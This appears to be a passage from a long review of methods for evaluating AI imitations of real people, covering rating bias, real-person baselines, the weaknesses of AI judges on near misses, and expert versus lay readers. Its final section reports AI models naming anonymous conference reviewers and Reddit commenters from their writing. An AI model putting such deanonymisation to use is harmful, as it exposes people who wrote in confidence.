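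Style is the obvious alternative explanation. About 70% of participants said afterwards that the two sources differed in word choice, and as many mentioned length. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. If so, the same features would have both raised GPT-4's ratings and let participants identify it. A later experiment, *A moral Turing test*, supports this reading, since features such as length and typing errors affected both whether people detected the machine and whether they agreed with it.

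People in that experiment were also more likely to agree with a justification if they believed a human had written it, regardless of who actually had. Herbold's raters and Aharoni's did not suspect that an AI was involved when they gave their ratings. If the researchers had told them beforehand, the same imitations would probably have scored lower.

### Why a better answer can be a worse imitation

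On some criteria, such as coherence, more always counts as better. Panellists on live television hesitate, lose the thread and start again, and GPT-4 Turbo doesn't, so its imitations scored far higher for coherence (an effect size of 1.25 for single replies). This result is fair as a measure of quality, but as a measure of fidelity it shows a large difference between the model and the people it was meant to resemble.

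An imitation can also score higher because its responses are more relevant than the real person's. Herbold and colleagues looked closely at 50 pairs in which raters had found the content different. Only the model had answered the question in 14 of them, and only the real person had in 2. If a politician habitually avoids questions, an imitation that answers them misrepresents that politician, but a rubric that rewards relevance will give it a higher score for doing so.

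One remedy is to score the imitation by how far its ratings are from the target's usual ratings. If a panellist's real replies average 3 for relevance, an imitation that gets 4.5 is as far off as one that gets 1.5. Colby and Hilf did this when they subtracted the patients' marks from PARRY's.

No reply should seem more authentic than a real one. The most likely reason the imitation still scored higher on authenticity is that raters let their general impression of a reply affect every mark they gave, which psychologists call a halo effect. A smooth, relevant reply seems more like something a public figure would say on television than a rambling one does.

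Herbold's own numbers offer some support for this once they are on a common scale:

| Imitation's lead in d' | One reply at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Relevance | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Authenticity | 0.66 | 0.31 |

People who saw both replies rated the imitation ahead in coherence and relevance by as much as people who saw only one, but they gave this less weight when judging authenticity. With the panellist's actual words in front of them, they seem to have been more willing to accept that a real person might put things badly. An experiment could test whether fluency is responsible by having an editor tidy up the real replies without changing what they say. If it is, the edited replies should get higher authenticity ratings. Herbold and colleagues ruled out length and spelling errors as explanations, but they didn't run this test.

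Raters also judge an answer against their own idea of the target, which for a public figure may be just a party, a job and a few well-known positions. The first paragraph of a Wikipedia article contains much the same information, so an imitation built from it will rarely surprise anyone, whereas real people sometimes disagree with their party or talk about something that happened that morning. This account fits the authenticity scores, which varied more for the real replies (standard deviation 0.79) than for the imitations (0.67). It is also consistent with the results for the swapped biographies, because a defence of the government sounds wrong from an opposition politician even to a rater who knows only the politician's party.

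Experts can also have stereotypes, though better informed ones. The Dennett scholars who chose the machine's answer about robots were comparing it with the Dennett of the 1980s.

### Choices can be reversed too

Discrimination tests can also favor the imitation over the real person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then said which was the human. When the prompt told GPT-4.5 to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, people chose it as the human 73% of the time. That is a d' of −0.87, a larger reversal than Herbold and colleagues found for authenticity.

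Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with their own ideas of how humans and AIs behave. A model can fit a judge's idea of a human better than a real person does. Some judges identified Weizenbaum's ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Unlike GPT-4.5, the real people weren't given a character to play, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have matched the model if they had received the same instructions.

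A sceptic could say that a model chosen 73% of the time has failed the test, since judges can evidently tell it from a human. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might beat another by a similar margin. This defence is reasonable when the question is whether something is human, but it doesn't work for a model of a particular person. If a test compared two sets of real answers from the same volunteer, neither set should win more than half the time. An imitation that wins 73% of the time is therefore as different from the volunteer, to the judges, as one that wins 27%.

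Jones and Bergen's main criterion for a pass was that judges should not pick out the human significantly more often than chance. A model also meets this criterion if judges choose it as the human more often than they choose the real person, so a study of fidelity to a person has to check for differences in both directions.

### Scoring the real person

A reversal is visible only if raters also score the target's genuine answers under the same rubric, which gives a real-person baseline. The *Question Time* imitations scored 3.95 out of 5 for authenticity. Without the baseline, a builder might see that as a good result with some room for improvement and try to raise it to 4.5. But the panellists themselves averaged 3.47, so a model that scored 4.5 would probably be less like them. This danger grows when a builder trains a model on such marks.

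Comparison with the baseline can also show that a result is better than it looks. GLM-4 accepted Qwen 3's best imitations as the blogger's work only 36% of the time, but it accepted the blogger's own posts only 30% of the time. GLM-4 was a very strict judge, with a criterion, c, of 1.0 when measured against other bloggers' posts.

A score for somebody else's answers is nearly as useful, because it marks the other end of the scale. Suppose another blogger's posts count as 0 and the target's own posts as 100. The imitations that Qwen 3 wrote from a style profile then score as follows:

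| Measure | Another blogger | The blogger | Imitation | Imitation on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits present | 39.0% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 411 |
| "Same author" verdicts | 7% | 30% | 29% | 96 |
| LUAR similarity | 0.626 | 0.756 | 0.502 | −95 |

Depending on the scale, the same 250 imitation posts score as four times as much like the blogger as the blogger's own posts, almost exactly as much, or less than a complete stranger's. The 411 is absurd because the two ends of the trait scale are less than four points apart, so a small change in either would move the score a great deal. Anyone who had first checked the rubric on real posts would have seen that it barely distinguished the blogger from other people, and could have discarded it before generating any imitations.

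For a baseline to be fair, the real answers have to resemble the imitations in everything except their source. Herbold's panellists and the model at least answered the same questions, but the panellists were speaking live and the model was composing text. Hesitant speech is the right standard for a model of how someone talks on television, but not for one that will draft the same person's newspaper articles. In Sawant's study, the imitations probably benefited from a shared topic, which would make the 30% for the blogger's own posts too low a baseline.

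The real answers also need to be new to everyone involved. If the builder trained the model on them, the imitation may repeat them. If the rubric's author read them before writing it, the criteria will fit them unusually well and the baseline will be too high. A circular rubric instead favors the imitation, because its criteria fit the description the builder gave the model.

Once a baseline has shown that raters favor the imitation, their ratings can still help identify the real answers. In Herbold's study, always choosing the less authentic-looking reply from a random pair of one real and one imitated reply would have found the real one about 68% of the time. But this method requires knowing in advance which way the raters lean, and that can change with the model or even the prompt. When Jones and Bergen removed the instructions about slang and shyness from the prompt, the share of people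 who chose GPT-4.5 as the human fell from 73% to 36%.

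## How well do AI judges' scores separate right from nearly right?

A rubric has to score slightly wrong answers lower than right ones, and most current tests of personas leave the scoring to an AI judge. The best of these judges easily recognize a reply that fits the opposite of a character's personality. They do much worse with replies that are only slightly wrong, partly because they give so many answers the same score.

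### A typical rubric

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested whether seven language models could stay in character over conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters were fictional and included HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Selene Mini, a small open-weight model trained to evaluate other models, marked each reply from 1 to 5 on three criteria. In shortened form, the rubric looks like this:

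| Mark | Knowledge | Style | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seriously contradicts the character's background | Doesn't fit the character's personality and values at all | Openly or repeatedly drops the role |
| 3 | Has some errors or gaps but is plausible overall | Fits in part, with noticeable lapses | Has some clear breaks |
| 5 | Contradicts nothing | Fits strongly in every respect | Never drops the role |

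The evasive answer "Ah, that's a tough one" from the first section could get a 5 for both knowledge and staying in character. The judge has a reason to mark it down only under the style criterion, which also covers values.

### Why high agreement can mean little

To check the judge, a member of the team rated 50 of the replies with the same rubric. Selene Mini's score was within one point of the human's for 94% of them and identical for 64%.

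Agreement within one point is easy to achieve on a five-point scale. Suppose a human gives a 5 to half of the answers, a 4 to 30%, a 3 to 15% and something lower to the remaining 5%. A program that gives every answer a 4 without reading it would be within one point of the human 95% of the time. Its AUC would be 0.5, because it would never rank one answer above another. If an in-character answer deserves a 5 and a near miss deserves a 4, a judge can give both the same score and still be within one point on each.

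Li and colleagues tested the same judge on near misses, and its AUC was only 0.63.

*From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports that two AI judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed more than 99% of the time. But this figure is based on the average relative difference between their scores, so two judges who gave nearly everything a 4 would also seem to agree almost perfectly. The paper's correlations are more informative. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other.

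A high correlation can come mostly from easy cases. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbots' answers to 5,000 general questions. When the answers came from similar models, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Adding one deliberately bad answer to each question raised the correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart. A persona test that mixes good imitations with very poor ones can make its judge look better in the same way.

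### Eighteen models within one mark

Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) show in *PersonaArena* how narrow the range of AI judges' scores can be. They had 18 models play ordinary people whose profiles came from blog posts, and three AI judges scored the results on eight criteria. The average scores ranged from 3.09 for Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, to 3.96 for GPT-5.1.

A narrow range of scores isn't a problem if the noise is smaller than the range. Shi and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.16 for these averages, so the test can distinguish the weakest models from the strongest, but it can't reliably rank models with similar scores. For example, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4.1 by 0.015, while GPT-4.1's average had a standard deviation of 0.14.

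Across all eight criteria, the panel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68. The individual judges' scores correlated at 0.33, 0.48 and 0.67, so the panel did barely better than its best judge.

Two of the judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2, were also among the 18 models tested. They ranked fourth and fifth, ahead of GPT-4o. Those rankings may be deserved, but AI judges can favour their own writing, and Qwen3-32B also played the other characters in every scene. A simple check would be to leave out the scores each judge gave itself.

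### Opposites and near misses

Li and colleagues directly measured how much harder near misses are to judge. They started with replies that each express one personality trait, such as agreeableness, at a high or low level. The easy version of their test keeps the reply but replaces the profile with its opposite, so a reply that suits a very open-minded person is paired with the profile of a closed-minded one. In the hard version, each correct pairing of profile and reply is set against two near misses, one with a reply meant for a different trait and the other with a profile for a different trait.

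In one example, a friend congratulates a writer named Eesha on finishing a book. The reply for high agreeableness thanks the friend for their support and kindness. One near miss pairs the high-agreeableness profile with the reply for high extraversion, which also thanks the friend but then proposes dinner and drinks that night. The other pairs the high-agreeableness reply with a profile of high neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and stress.

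It isn't obvious that an agreeable person wouldn't take a friend out to dinner, or that an anxious one wouldn't be grateful. The correct answers depend on which trait each reply was meant to express, so even a perfect reader would sometimes disagree with them. Human performance is therefore a better standard than 100%. Three graduate students rated 50 groups with the same 1-to-5 rubric as the AI judges:

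| Judge | AUC, opposite traits | AUC, near misses | Near-miss groups ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 4% |
| Selene Mini | 0.85 | 0.63 | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 0.76 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 45% |
| Humans | 0.99 | 0.88 | 75% |

The last column gives the share of groups in which the correct pairing scored strictly higher than both near misses. GPT-5.4's d' fell from about 3.3 with opposites to 1.1 with near misses, while the humans' d' fell from about 3.6 to 1.6. The humans' 75% comes from only 50 groups, so it has a margin of error of about 12 points, but the humans were clearly ahead.

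These personas are also much simpler than a real person. Each profile in this test describes one trait in about a sentence, and a third test set uses short descriptions of characters such as Pinocchio. A model of a real person might get the temperament right and an opinion wrong, and a test of single traits can't include that kind of near miss. A judge may also have far more information about a real person, so scores for a model of a named individual could be higher or lower.

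### How ties turn 78% into 45%

GPT-5.4's AUC of 0.78 and its 45% success rate across groups are calculated from the same scores. Part of the gap arises because the correct pairing must outscore both rivals to succeed in a group. The rest comes from ties, which count as half a success in the AUC but as a failure in the group measure.

The published figures show that ties matter. Within groups, GPT-5.4 ranked 79% of pairs correctly, counting each tie as half. Without ties, it would have ranked the other 21% wrongly, an average of 0.42 pairs per group. At most 42% of groups could then have contained a wrongly ranked pair, so GPT-5.4 would have ranked at least 58% of groups correctly, but it ranked only 45% correctly. By the same arithmetic, the correct pairing beat one near miss and tied with the other in at least 26% of groups.

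Llama 3.1 is a more extreme case. It put the correct pairing alone in first place in only 4% of groups, while picking one of the three pairings at random would succeed 33% of the time. The rate was this low because Llama gave most pairings the same score. Its AUC of 0.58 shows that it wasn't ranking them backwards.

### What splitting the rubric repairs

Li and colleagues' own method replaces the single mark with a separate question for each of their three dimensions: task framing, attitude to the other speaker, and style. For each one, the judge gets three descriptions to choose from. For a very agreeable persona's attitude to the other speaker, they are roughly "warm and accommodating", "mixed or hard to tell" and "blunt". The program doesn't ask the judge to pick one. It reads off the probability that the judge assigns to each description, and takes the probability of the one that fits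 the persona as the score for that question. The final score is the average of the three:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) / 3

This method almost eliminates ties, because two replies that would both get a 4 on the ordinary rubric might score 0.74 and 0.69. With opposite traits, Qwen 2.5's share of correct groups exactly equaled its pair score, which is possible only if it never gave tied scores.

With this method, Qwen 2.5 ranked 68% of the near-miss groups correctly, compared with 37% when it gave a single mark. GPT-5.4 ranked 45% correctly, although its AUC was slightly higher, at 0.78 to Qwen's 0.76. Much of Qwen's lead came from avoiding ties rather than from being much better at recognizing personas.

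The three dimensions seem to matter less than the scoring method. When Li and colleagues only told GPT-5.4 to consider the same dimensions before scoring, it went from 45% to 47%. The same prompt lowered Qwen 2.5 from 37% to 28%. When Qwen answered one of the three questions and the program read off the probabilities, it reached 61% or 62%, depending on the question. So a single dimension accounts for over three-quarters of the improvement.

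There are still two possible explanations: the specific descriptions in each question and the finer scale. Averaging the ordinary marks from 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities, would give the old rubric a fine scale too and show how much the descriptions add.

Splitting the rubric also helps a builder find what is wrong with a reply. Human annotators marked which dimensions each reply violated, and the dimension the method scored lowest was one of these for 63% of near misses and 75% of opposites. The method needs the judge's internal probabilities, so Li and colleagues ran it only on open-weight models.

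### Do choices recover what scores hide?

Landesberg tested whether a judge can detect differences between answers it scores equally. GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. It first scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, then compared the two directly and chose the better one or a tie.

| | Separate scores | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Pairs ranked correctly, ties counting half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
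| Equivalent d' | 0.4 | 1.2 |

In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference scores favoured one. When it compared the two answers in these pairs directly, it picked the better one 78.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It could therefore often detect a difference that its scores did not reflect.

A longer scale is no cure by itself. GPT-5 had 101 possible scores and used about 20 of them.

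*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ranking whole systems. When AI judges score answers one at a time, each judge is biased towards particular systems, and adding questions doesn't cancel out that bias. With a generic rubric, this limits the reliability of one judge's ranking to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. A better-designed scoring prompt raises the limit to 0.80. Asking the judge to choose between each system's answer and one from a fixed rival system raises it to 0.99, provided the researchers balance the order of the answers. A reliable ranking can still be inaccurate, since judges can agree because of a shared bias towards longer answers.

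Choices can also be far more sensitive than scores to a feature that arguably has nothing to do with quality. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges for recorded speech, one judge gave about 85% of recordings the same score with and without added silence. When it had to choose between the two versions, it picked the one with added silence only 7% of the time.

### When choosing misleads the judge

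To test whether style distracts AI judges, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that a judge had rejected and had another model rewrite them to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. When judges compared two answers directly, they reversed their verdicts about 35% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, the ranking of the two answers changed only 9% of the time.

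This robustness comes partly from coarse scoring. On pairs of equally good answers, separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, and a judge that gives everything the same mark is hard to mislead. But coarse scoring can't fully explain the robustness. When Tripathi and colleagues made answers that broke formatting instructions sound more assertive, judges choosing between these and correct answers became much less accurate, while judges scoring each answer separately still identified the better one about as often as before.

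The judges in that study were open-weight models from 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because those models strongly favoured one position and the team couldn't get the probabilities needed to correct for that bias.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models gave pairs of answers average scores that differed by less than 0.4 on a 10-point scale, and neither difference was statistically significant. When asked to choose between the answers, the models still picked a winner, but they often picked the other answer when asked again.

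Landesberg's judge had useful information that its tied scores didn't show, while these judges may have had very little. Repeating each comparison in both orders can help tell these cases apart. If the same answer keeps winning, the judge is responding to something in it, although that could be its length or tone. If the winner changes, the choice provides no more information than the tie did.

Comparing every pair of answers also takes more computation as the number of answers grows. Landesberg found that pairwise comparison was worse than scoring each answer once at finding the best of four answers, after accounting for how much text the judge had to process.

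None of these comparisons of scores and choices involved personas. They show that an AI judge can detect differences that its scores don't show, but the size of the effect could be quite different for a model of a person. Tone can distract a judge, but it is also evidence of whether an answer sounds like a particular person.

### Must a judge know who is speaking?

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that an AI judge must first show it can tell who is speaking before anyone trusts its ratings. They reason that a judge without this ability can't say how well someone is playing a role.

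Their test gives the judge a line by a known character and a reply by an unknown one. The judge divides 100% probability among four candidates for who gave the reply (five in one part of the test). Most of the 28,565 items come from English novels, and the rest come from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject to people of different ages. In the fiction items, the wrong candidates are characters whose descriptions resemble the right one's. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the right candidate the highest probability 68.8% of the time, while 20 human volunteers averaged 90.8%.

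The argument is partly right. If a judge can't distinguish Ron Weasley's lines from Hermione Granger's, it can't mark down an imitation of Ron that sounds like Hermione under any rubric. But rating is easier than this test because the judge is told which character the reply should fit. A judge that confuses Ron with Hermione could still detect that a reply sounds like neither of them. Identification therefore matters more when the likely mistakes are closer to the target character.

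Passing the test wouldn't prove that a judge can rate a portrayal either. In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and somebody replies. A human reader inferred from Harry's thought that the reply was Ron's. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. The human used the better clue for identifying the speaker, but that clue doesn't show whether the reply is in character. Gemini got the speaker wrong while considering whether the reply suited the character, which is what a rubric rating is meant to measure.

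The scores are also less alarming than they look, partly because Zhou and colleagues had discarded every item on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right candidate more than 50%, which removed the easy items. If the task is treated as a four-choice test, a score of 68.8% corresponds to a d' of about 1.45, or 85% correct with a single rival. The right candidate was among Gemini's top two 93% of the time.

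The human volunteers answered only 50 items, all of which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative choice because the items were hard for models. But such items aren't necessarily hard for people, so the volunteers' average on the full test could be higher or lower. Their advantage is clear only for novels, where they scored 93% on 45 items. They averaged 60% on the three screenplay items, the same as Gemini's score for all the screenplays, but three items are too few for a reliable comparison.

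Some items are themselves faulty. One example lists Huck Finn and Huckleberry Finn as separate candidates. Another marks Tywin Lannister, from the *Game of Thrones* novels, as the speaker, but the accompanying explanation is an argument that it must be his son Tyrion.

Models improved quickly on this test, from 33% for GPT-3.5 to 41% for GPT-4o and 58% for GPT-4.1. Models trained to reason at length generally did best, while ByteDance's role-play versions of its Doubao models did worse than the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, and there seems to be no published result for a newer judge. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) still cites 69% as the best reported score. Current models may do much better. A fair comparison with people would give both groups the same random sample of items.

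## How much does the result depend on who is judging?

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons a judge may be unable to tell a real answer from an imitation. In a failure of encoding, the text contains no trace of its source, so no judge could do better than guessing. In a failure of readout, the judge overlooks or misreads a trace that is there. The psychiatrists who couldn't tell RANDOM-PARRY from a patient are a clear case of a readout failure, since other psychiatrists rated its replies as far more disordered.

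Judges score about 50% in a two-choice test whether the texts contain nothing that distinguishes them or the judges miss it, so one group's results can't show which happened. A second judge can sometimes show that the first group missed something, because if any person or program reliably tells the texts apart, the texts must differ in some way.

### People fell behind while the trace remained

Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story and explain why a character lied, joked or misunderstood. They kept only fully correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the AI by its mistakes, and paired each AI answer with a person's answer to the same story. This gave 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Half were asked to find the AI's answer and half the person's. GPT-5 also judged the GPT-5 pairs.

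| Judge | AI that wrote the foil | d' when asked for the AI's answer | d' when asked for the person's answer | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 77% and 72% |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 65% and 55% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 | 92% and 90% |

The last column is an estimate. Zhao and colleagues didn't divide their d' values by √2, and with eight judgements per pair, the usual correction for perfect scores caps d' at 2.56. With so few judgements, the average d' rises almost in proportion to the share correct, and each 0.1 of d' corresponds to about two percentage points above 50%. GPT-5's results are therefore closer to perfect than a d' of 2 usually implies.

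To measure how much the answers revealed about their source, the team trained a simple classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which features go with which source. Using twelve features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, it separated 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. So the newer model's answers were a little closer to people's, but most of the telltale differences remained, and people had become much worse at using them.

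One reason is that people still judged by length. This had worked well against GPT-4's long answers, but GPT-5's were about as long as people's. GPT-5's answers instead had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People who often used chatbots had partly adjusted. When asked to find the AI's answer, they gave weight to both differences and did better than people who rarely used chatbots.

Unlike the people, the classifier learned from labelled answers and had a researcher's hand markings of the needless repetition in every answer. Its score measures what the texts contain, and it would be unfair to expect the same from someone who sees one pair and gets no feedback.

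When judges see one answer from an AI and one from a person, identifying either answer also identifies the other. Yet people asked to find the AI's answer had a d' of 0.77, while those asked to find the person's had a d' of 0.27. Both groups judged the same pairs, so the texts can't explain the gap. People may have a clearer idea of how a chatbot writes than of how a person does, which would fit the finding that experience with chatbots helped only when the question was about the AI. A study that asks "Which is the imitation?" may therefore get a different result from one that asks "Which is real?"

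GPT-5 was good at choosing but poor at explaining its choices. Its explanations listed greater detail, easier reading and a more analytical tone as signs of AI writing, but the texts it picked as AI-written tended to be less detailed, harder to read and less analytical. People's explanations matched their choices better. An AI judge's explanation is therefore an unreliable guide for a builder who wants to know what gave an imitation away.

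None of these judges had a particular person to recognize. They were answering only the question of human or machine.

### Trained readers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the judges' expertise made a large difference until the imitations improved. Human writers and AI models followed the same instructions to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers then saw one human and one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style.

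The human writers had trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The readers were 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Some of the AI excerpts came from models given only a prompt. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers fine-tuned for 30 of the authors, each on one author's complete works.

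| Which excerpt is closer to the author's style? | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, odds ratio | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted AI, share of choices | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, odds ratio | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned AI, share of choices | 74% | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI. Trained readers chose the fine-tuned AI 74% of the time, a preference of less than three to one, even though the odds ratio was 8.16. The published figures fit a ratio that divides the odds of choosing the AI's excerpt (about 2.86) by the odds of choosing the human's (about 0.35), which is the same as squaring the AI's odds. The table's shares for the prompted AI come from reversing that calculation.

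With prompted imitations, trained readers preferred the trained human imitator to the AI 71% of the time, but a builder who tested only general readers would have concluded that the two were equally good. With fine-tuned imitations, both groups preferred the AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 22 percentage points to six.

In every comparison, though, readers chose between two imitations, one by the AI and one by a human. The authors' own writing was never an option, so the 80% doesn't show that the AI wrote more like Atwood than Atwood does, or even that readers would have failed to pick out a genuine page of Atwood beside the AI's. To test that, the researchers would have needed unfamiliar passages by the authors themselves.

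The general readers' 51% is also hard to interpret, because it could come from people who saw no difference or from people with firm but opposite opinions. Either way, they had almost no shared standard for what the author sounded like. Their agreement with one another was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.10 compared with 0.58 for trained readers (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

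Trained readers may have been better at recognizing chatbots than at recognizing authors. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, trained readers chose a text less often the more AI-like Pangram rated it, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the rating. Trained readers switched to preferring the model's excerpts once fine-tuning had removed the chatbot's habits. But fine-tuning also taught the model the author's style, and the study can't separate the two effects. Clichés and similar features accounted for only about a sixth of the link between Pangram's ratings and the trained readers' choices.

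### Friends and colleagues

In the Dennett test, experts on Dennett's work did little better than blog readers. Judges who know the target personally might have a larger advantage. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) tested this with email in *Panza*. Volunteers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on their own messages, and acquaintances judged the results.

Each judge read 20 emails supposedly from someone they knew. The person had written five of them. Five came from a model trained on most of that person's emails, five from a model trained on only 75, and five from Llama without fine-tuning. The judges knew that a computer had written some of the emails but not how many. They marked each email as credible or suspicious.

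| Who wrote the email | Marked suspicious | d' compared with genuine emails |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 6 of 25 | |
| Model trained on most of the emails | 7 of 25 | 0.12 |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 | 0.24 |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 | 1.06 |

The result for plain Llama is useful because it shows that these judges could spot a poor imitation. They treated the fine-tuned models' emails almost like genuine ones. With only 25 emails of each kind, however, the d' for the better model could be as high as about 0.9, enough to pick the real email from a pair 73% of the time. Even that limit is too tight, because the judgements came in batches from a handful of people. (The paper describes three pairs of volunteers but reports results for five subjects.)

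The test also gave the judges little chance to use what they knew about the person. Another model wrote each instruction by summarizing an email the person had sent, in enough detail to recreate it, so the models being tested supplied only the wording. An acquaintance who knew the person's opinions well would have found nothing wrong with the opinions in the emails. The judges didn't see the instructions, so they couldn't tell whether an email suited its purpose.

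In a second test, three groups of participants tried to match emails to four models. Two of the models imitated people the participants knew, one imitated a stranger who had worked at the energy company Enron, and one was plain Llama. The participants correctly matched about 64% of the emails that imitated their acquaintances. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare this with 25% for random guessing, which makes the result look better than it is, because a judge who ruled out the Enron employee and Llama and then guessed between the two acquaintances would get 50%. One group got 77%, clearly above that level, while another got only about 50%.

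### An outsider among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. He learned to discuss the subject but couldn't do the calculations or help build the equipment. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of whether gravitational-wave physicists could tell him from a fellow physicist.

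In the first, one of these physicists put seven technical questions to Collins and to a colleague. Nine others read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this ability interactional expertise. Their boldest hypothesis is that someone who has learned a field only by talking with its members can, in principle, match them in any test that uses language alone. They didn't really believe it, and in 2007 they began running imitation games with blind people to find where it failed, but to their surprise it didn't. They admit that the hypothesis is hard to test, because someone who fails may not have had enough chance to learn the language, and someone who passes may have picked up more than language. If the hypothesis is even roughly right, fooling the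 best-informed judges in writing doesn't show that the writer can do what the target does.

In 2015 Collins repeated the test with marks instead of choices. The nine people who answered the eight new questions were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself. Several groups then marked all 72 answers in random order, from 1 for an answer that showed no knowledge of the field to 4 for one that did. Each person's maximum total was 32.

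| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew the subject a little | Marks from 2 physicists in other fields | Marks from 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 18 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 18 | 19 |

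The insiders saw a ten-point gap between their colleagues' answers and those of the social scientists. Social scientists with some knowledge of the subject saw a gap of seven points, the other physicists saw four, and social scientists with no knowledge of it saw none. All these groups read the same answers, so the differences come from the judges. There were very few judges, but the differences run in the expected direction.

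A physicist from another field was the only marker to separate the insiders clearly from Collins, giving them 25 and him 19. Collins finds this puzzling and suggests that the marker may have been responding to style. With only one such marker, it could easily be luck. But a judge who can't follow the physics has to rely on something else, and might notice a difference that an expert reading for content ignores.

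Collins marked the answers too, and he made mistakes. When one question asked what an underground detector would gain from its location, he thought all the physicists had got it wrong. After many inquiries, he discovered that his own explanation had been correct ten years earlier but no longer was. Like the experts who remembered the Dennett of the 1980s, he marked down right answers because his knowledge was out of date. An AI judge whose training data ends before the target's latest change of mind could make the same error.

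### AI judges that can name the author

AI models are unreliable when they score near misses, but the strongest of them have become very good at identifying a text's source. Desai and colleagues gave models released over two years the same 860 documents and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. Any AI text that GPT-4o misattributed but Fable identified therefore contained a trace of its origin that GPT-4o missed.

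These models can also name individuals. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews, one at a time, of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. The organizers had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. Fable named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews without a web search, a list of candidates or writing samples. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, this rose to 76% when it had the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. The people in most discrimination tests choose among only two to five answers.

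The result depends heavily on how familiar the model is with the person. On Reddit, Fable named the writer of 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people with none. Models' ratings of their own familiarity also predict their success. Fable rated its familiarity with reviewers' names from 0 to 3, then identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Researchers could ask an AI judge to rate its familiarity with their target before using it. Otherwise they might mistake the judge's unfamiliarity with the person for evidence of a good imitation.

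A judge that recognizes someone's real writing may still accept a fake. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. They then asked Opus who had written each comment. For 74 of the 166 users whom Opus both reported knowing and could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target. This never happened for the 149 users whom it neither knew nor could identify.

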